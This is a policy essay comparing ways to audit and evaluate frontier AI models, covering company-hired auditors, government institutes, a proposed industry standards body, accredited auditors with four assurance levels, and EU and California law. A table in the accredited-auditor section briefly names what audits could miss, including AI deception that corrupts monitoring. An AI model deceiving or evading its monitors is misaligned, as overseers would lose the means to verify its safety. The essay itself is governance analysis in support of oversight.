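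Competitors are still worth using to find problems, because they employ many of the people who are best at attacking models. If one company finds a way around another's safeguards, anyone with access can check that it works, whatever the finder's motives. A competitor's opinion that a model is safe enough deserves much less trust.

### Auditors whom each company hires

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent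 board committee that oversees the rest.

Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump told reporters the companies were "really going to be policing each other". In practice, each company will hire its own auditor. The accord creates no new legal duties, and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

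*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The board committees should also meet by the end of January, but the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* commits the companies only to "aim" for this.

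The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month earlier than the deadline for the standards they might apply. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish shared standards, but the January deadline applies only to internal standards, which could differ across all six companies. Each auditor could then truthfully report that its client's controls worked, and readers would still not know whether one company's controls were as strict as another's. External examiners had the same difficulty comparing departments that followed their own rules.

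An evaluator that works with several companies is better placed to compare them. METR examined internal models at four developers in early 2026, which gave it a wider view of its field than most external examiners get of theirs. But nobody is responsible for arranging such overlap, and any developer can end it by hiring a different evaluator next time. The six auditors could get part of the benefit with little effort if they all judged the same set of cases before starting their audits and published how often they agreed.

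### Government institutes

A government institute can give the same test to every developer's model, which is the most direct way to compare them. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to do this with Zero Energy, its simulated company network. The institute owns the test, can keep it secret and can rerun it next year, so it could detect drift over time as well as differences between companies.

However, the AI Security Institute has no power over the verdict. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements". It wants to work with developers and its American counterpart on good practice that could later inform formal standards. The counterpart is the part of NIST that drafted the American advice on testing, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

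American national security agencies can't approve or block a launch either. Under an executive order described in Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), developers can choose whether to give these agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models for a 30-day review. In October, the administration's AI task force also told developers to report incidents of rogue behaviour, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Incident reports can show that a model should not have passed an earlier evaluation, but only after an incident has occurred.

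External examiners at English universities could not measure the effect of more generous degree rules, but the Office for Students could, because it had the legal power to obtain a whole group's marks. An AI institute that relies on invitations can make this kind of comparison only among companies that choose to cooperate, and companies with problems to hide have the most reason to refuse.

Giving an institute more power would also make governments more tempted to control it. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. A government could delay a result that embarrassed a favoured company or hurry one that embarrassed a critic. A legal duty to publish results by a fixed date, and a director whom ministers could not easily dismiss, would make such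 interference harder, although the government could still cut the institute's budget.

### An industry standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed a body that could eventually refuse to pass a model. It would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms under federal supervision. Its board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Industry would probably provide most of the funding, because the body would need expensive staff and a great deal of computing power.

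The body would choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold. Any model above the threshold would count as "Frontier-class", whichever country it came from. Developers would at first submit these models for review voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved reliable, Frontier-class models would have to pass it before deployment in the US market. Developers would help write the early tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that companies could not train their models on the answers.

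A compulsory pass would give auditors much more power than external examiners have, making them more like the national council that awarded the polytechnics' degrees until 1992. The council did not have to persuade polytechnics to accept its advice, because their students could not get degrees without its approval.

Hassabis's proposal could cause drift because he suggests updating the tests about once a quarter to begin with. Anthropic released a new version of its strongest model roughly every ten to twelve weeks in the second half of 2026, so it could face a different set of tests with almost every release. A pass in March would then be comparable to a pass in June only if the body linked the two sets of tests and adjusted the limit.

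The definition of a frontier model would also change as AI improved. A model released in 2029 might not need a pass even though an equally capable one had needed it in 2027, because the leading models had since improved. This could be justified if defences had improved too, but the body would have to show that they had. A safer rule would add a fixed limit for each serious hazard. For example, any model able to give substantial help with a biological weapon would need a pass, however far it was behind the leading models.

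#### What happened to the proposal

*Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported that the essay had prompted talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working on a standards body, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but decided to go ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

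*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authority, whose name is tentative, would probably set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. Its founders had not said how it would enforce any of this. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. As of the first week of December 2026, there was no public sign that it had opened.

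Without federal oversight, the authority would resemble FINRA much less than its founders intended. American law requires most brokerage firms to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules. An AI company could leave the planned authority after failing a test and keep releasing models.

Hassabis suggests that the body he proposes could coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough. Competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law, but government supervision would make such an agreement easier to defend.

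The history of external examining gives another reason to worry about an industry body. When MPs proposed a national pool of examiners in 2009, the universities' representative bodies set up their own review, which rejected the idea. Their concerns about cost and bureaucracy may have been sincere, but they were also deciding how much independent scrutiny their own members would face.

### Accredited auditors under an overseer

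Brundage and colleagues propose private auditors overseen by an "auditor of auditors", similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. A nonprofit overseer would write standards for auditors, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that might do the auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations could gain business from the scheme, but they would also have to accept inspections.

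Not all audits deserve the same confidence, so the proposal has four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can use | Rough cost | What could still escape them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Prompts to several versions of the model, and a limited set of company documents | $300,000–600,000 | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and practices that differ from the documents |
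| 2. Moderate | Several months | Some model internals, internal records and interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years | All model internals, and any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

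Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for all frontier developers and, fairly soon, Level 2 for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought Level 2 would be feasible by the middle of the year and Level 3 by early 2027 at best. METR's work at Anthropic that autumn does not exactly match either Level 1 or Level 2. METR had the interviews and internal records of a Level 2 audit, but it did not test the unreleased models. Anthropic also cancelled a check of how it divided its computing power, although Level 2 auditors would normally see records of this.

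An assurance level describes how sure an auditor is that a company met a requirement, not how strict the requirement was. Suppose one company's policy requires its safeguards to block 80% of dangerous requests, and another's requires 95%. A Level 2 audit might confirm that the first company blocks 85%, while a Level 1 audit finds that the second blocks 96%. The first company would have the higher assurance level but the weaker protection. This could easily happen, because auditors would judge each company partly against its own policies. Audit reports should therefore state the requirement alongside the assurance level, and two passes would be comparable only if auditors had applied the same requirement.

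Audits would also have to keep up with releases. A Level 2 audit takes months, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time it ends. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions on which each finding depends, and want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. An external examiner's annual report does not lapse in this way. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance from time to time, and review new models and serious incidents as they arose.

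Cost is a weak objection for large companies. Level 2 audits of all six signatories of the accord would cost about $6 million at the lower estimate, less than the $10 million or more that each large developer would pay into the voluntary fund proposed by Koivula and Tlaie. The estimates are very uncertain, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor for money to be the main obstacle. Trained auditors are likely to be scarcer than money.

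This design best addresses the weaknesses of external examining because an overseer would check the auditors, whereas nobody routinely tested whether external examiners' judgements were right. Even so, the overseer could easily end up checking whether auditors had completed the right forms, as many examiners did with departments. To prevent this, it could give a sample of each auditor's cases to another auditor, without the original verdicts, and investigate any disagreements.

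### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Following its Code of Practice is one way to show compliance. Signatories promise to have independent evaluators test their models, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process, or if they searched early and openly for a qualified evaluator and found none. The first exception is sound only if independent evaluators tested the older model.

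Developers may refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in July 2025, but must then show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The European Commission enforces compliance, mainly through its AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

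The Commission therefore has the power that external examiners and AI evaluators mostly lack. But it does not approve each model before release, and signatories still define their own risk levels and decide which are acceptable. As a result, two companies could comply with the code while holding their models to different standards. The AI Office receives reports from all the signatories, so it is well placed to compare these definitions and publish the differences.

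California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

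Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law leaves companies to design their own precautions and publish the evidence because they know most about their models, and gives public bodies powers to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, and Singer and colleagues expect that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

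SB 53 makes it riskier for companies to break their promises, but it does not require them to make the same promises. A company that promises to stop development at a low threshold could face a penalty for continuing, while a company that never made the promise could not. This gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. Legislators could reduce the problem by setting a minimum threshold that applies regardless of what a company's framework says.

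### The designs side by side

The table includes external examining for comparison. "Nobody" means that the design gives the task to no one, although someone might still volunteer.

| Design | Who sets the standard? | Who aligns evaluators? | Who sees all developers? | Who detects drift? | Who can refuse a pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External examining | Each university, within national descriptions | Nobody regularly | The regulator in England, but no examiner | The regulator, often years later | The university's own examination board |
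| Developers testing each other | Each reviewer | Nobody | Nobody, unless every company tests every other | Nobody | Only the developer under review |
| Auditors hired by each company | Mostly the developer | Nobody | Nobody, though some evaluators see several | The auditor, while the contract lasts | The auditor can withhold approval but cannot stop a release |
| Government institutes | Developers set thresholds, and institutes write tests | The institutes' international network, in part | The institute, if developers cooperate | The institute, if it repeats its tests | Nobody in Britain or the United States |
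| Hassabis's proposed body | The body | The body | The body, for models above its benchmark threshold | The body | The body, once a pass becomes compulsory |
| Planned Standards Authority | The authority | The authority, by certifying auditors | The authority, but only for members | Not yet clear | Not yet clear |
| Accredited auditors | Developers' policies, the law and industry practice | The overseer | The overseer, through audit reports | Auditors, with the overseer checking across companies | The auditor can refuse approval, but only a law or contract can stop a release |
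| EU law | The Act and the code, with developers defining risk levels | The AI Office, if it adopts its scoring of evaluators | The AI Office, for models on the EU market | The AI Office | The Commission, after release |

Existing arrangements are weakest at getting different evaluators to apply the same standards, and external examining has the same gap. A single developer has little reason to pay for this calibration, because the benefit goes mostly to people comparing it with its rivals. Someone responsible for the whole field therefore needs to take on the task.

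Hassabis's proposal fills every column, but it assigns nearly all of them to a single body, which would write the tests, run them, decide when they were out of date and judge the result. If that body let its standard slip, its own staff would be the people best placed to notice. The scheme of accredited auditors divides the work more safely but does not create a common threshold.

### Objections to a common body

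#### Control by those who pay

Critics of self-regulation doubt that companies will fund a body that causes them serious trouble. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers will reduce the harm. Supporters can reply that FINRA also gets its funding largely from the firms it regulates, and that few other sources could pay for the staff and computing power.

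FINRA's members cannot withdraw their money after an unwelcome decision. An AI body could copy this protection before any law required it. Companies could sign contracts fixing their contributions for five years, and people with no stake in any developer could hold most of the board seats. The companies would still have written the original rules, so an outside review of those rules after the first year would be worthwhile.

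#### Smaller and open-weight developers

A compulsory test could protect large companies from new competitors. A $500,000 audit would cost 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 10% for one that earns $5 million. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would spare most start-ups and universities. A small company that reached the frontier would still pay the full cost, so fees should rise with revenue.

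Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and remove its safeguards, and its developer cannot recall it or add protections later. An evaluator would therefore have to judge the model without its safeguards and after some extra training by a skilled user. Some open-weight models would fail this test even though equally capable closed models with good protections passed. These results would reflect a real difference in what attackers can do, though developers may find them unfair.

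Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint if closed-model companies write the rules. The seats Hassabis proposes for open-source representatives would help, as would a rule that the body may restrict an open-weight model only for a named hazard that it has tested for.

#### Meta's opposition

Gold reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had advised Trump against the standards body. Two weeks later Zuckerberg signed the accord and told reporters that it was "a start", so he does not object to all outside scrutiny. Meta has reason to be cautious about the body because three of its competitors would run it, write the tests and perhaps learn about Meta's models before release.

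The other companies would not solve the problem by going ahead without Meta. Only three of the accord's six signatories are known to be planning the authority. If its standards were strict, companies outside it could release models sooner, which would put members under pressure to relax the standards. Standards lax enough to attract every company might change very little. A government could resolve this by making the standard compulsory or, more quickly, by refusing to buy models that had not passed. Brundage and colleagues recommend using public procurement in a similar way.

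Two rules could address Meta's possible worry about secrecy: rivals could comment on the tests in general but not see another company's results, and nobody on leave from a developer could work on a competitor's evaluation.

#### One mistake that reaches everyone

If one body tests every model by the same method, a fault in the method affects every result. Suppose five developers each submit a dangerous model, and any evaluator has a 10% chance of missing the danger.

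Suppose five developers each have a dangerous model, and an evaluator has a 10% chance of wrongly passing each one. If each developer has a different evaluator and the evaluators' errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one model passes (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>), but only a one in 100,000 chance that all five do. If a single body makes the same judgement about all five, there is a 10% chance that they all pass and a 90% chance that none does. The average number of mistakes is the same under both designs. Which design is better depends on the hazard. An attacker might need only one dangerous model, which favours the single body. But a hidden fault in every leading model could be much harder to recover from, and separate evaluators make that outcome less likely.

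Two independent evaluators for each developer would do better than either arrangement. If both had to approve a model, the chance that at least one of the five passed would fall to about 5%. This works only if the evaluators use different methods, since two teams running the same faulty test would make the same mistake. Evaluators can still share a common threshold, but the body that sets it should not prescribe a single way of measuring it.

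#### National reach

A US requirement that models pass an evaluation does not apply in countries that have not adopted it. Hassabis's rule would cover foreign models deployed in the American market, and the EU's Act covers foreign models placed on the EU market. But a government cannot easily stop people from downloading an open-weight model released elsewhere, and an attacker abroad can use such a model without a licence.

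A wider arrangement has some support. Stan's article on the planned authority reports that 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight in September 2026. Countries could start by recognising each other's tests, as they do for many manufactured goods, while each keeps the power to refuse a pass. They would first have to show that their evaluators reach the same verdicts on the same models.

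Recognition will be hardest between the United States and China, where each side would suspect the other of hiding models or going easy on its own companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest their fourth assurance level for such agreements because it does not depend on trusting the company under audit. They thought this level might be feasible by late 2027 if substantial investment began soon. Musk's idea of mutual review could begin earlier, but reviewers could examine only the models that the other side chose to show them.

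### Which parts could work together

Most of these designs do different jobs, so they can be combined. The main risk is giving too many of the jobs to the same people. In American accounting, one body writes the accounting rules for companies, another oversees the auditors, and private firms carry out the audits. AI auditing could be divided in a similar way.

An industry body is well suited to drafting the common standard, because developers know what is measurable. A public authority should approve the thresholds, so that companies do not make the final decision on how much danger is acceptable. Government institutes could then run a small set of secret tests on every frontier model and repeat them on archived models each year. The institutes already have the staff and the tests, but companies can decline testing unless the institutes get a legal right of access.

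A common test cannot show whether a company's safeguards work in daily use or whether its managers followed the verdict rule. Accredited auditors should check both inside each company, at Level 2 for the leading developers. The overseer would assign the auditors, organise calibration and give some of their cases to a second auditor. Competitors could send attacks and difficult cases to the overseer but would not vote on the result.

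The power to refuse a pass should go to a regulator that has to explain its decisions and hear appeals. In the EU, the Commission already has part of this power. In the United States, granting it would take a new law, and Trump opposes federal legislation. The nearest substitute is for government buyers to accept only models that passed under the common standard. Developers could still sell failing models to other customers, but those that wanted government contracts would have a financial reason to pass.

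The accord's six signatories could start before any of these bodies exist. They are due to adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. If they all adopted the same text, with the same threshold for at least one hazard, their new auditors would have a common standard to measure against. The auditors could then judge 60 shared cases before examining their own clients, and publish the agreement table and the assurance level of each audit. Even a single refusal would be informative, because readers could ask the company which part of the common standard it was unwilling to meet.
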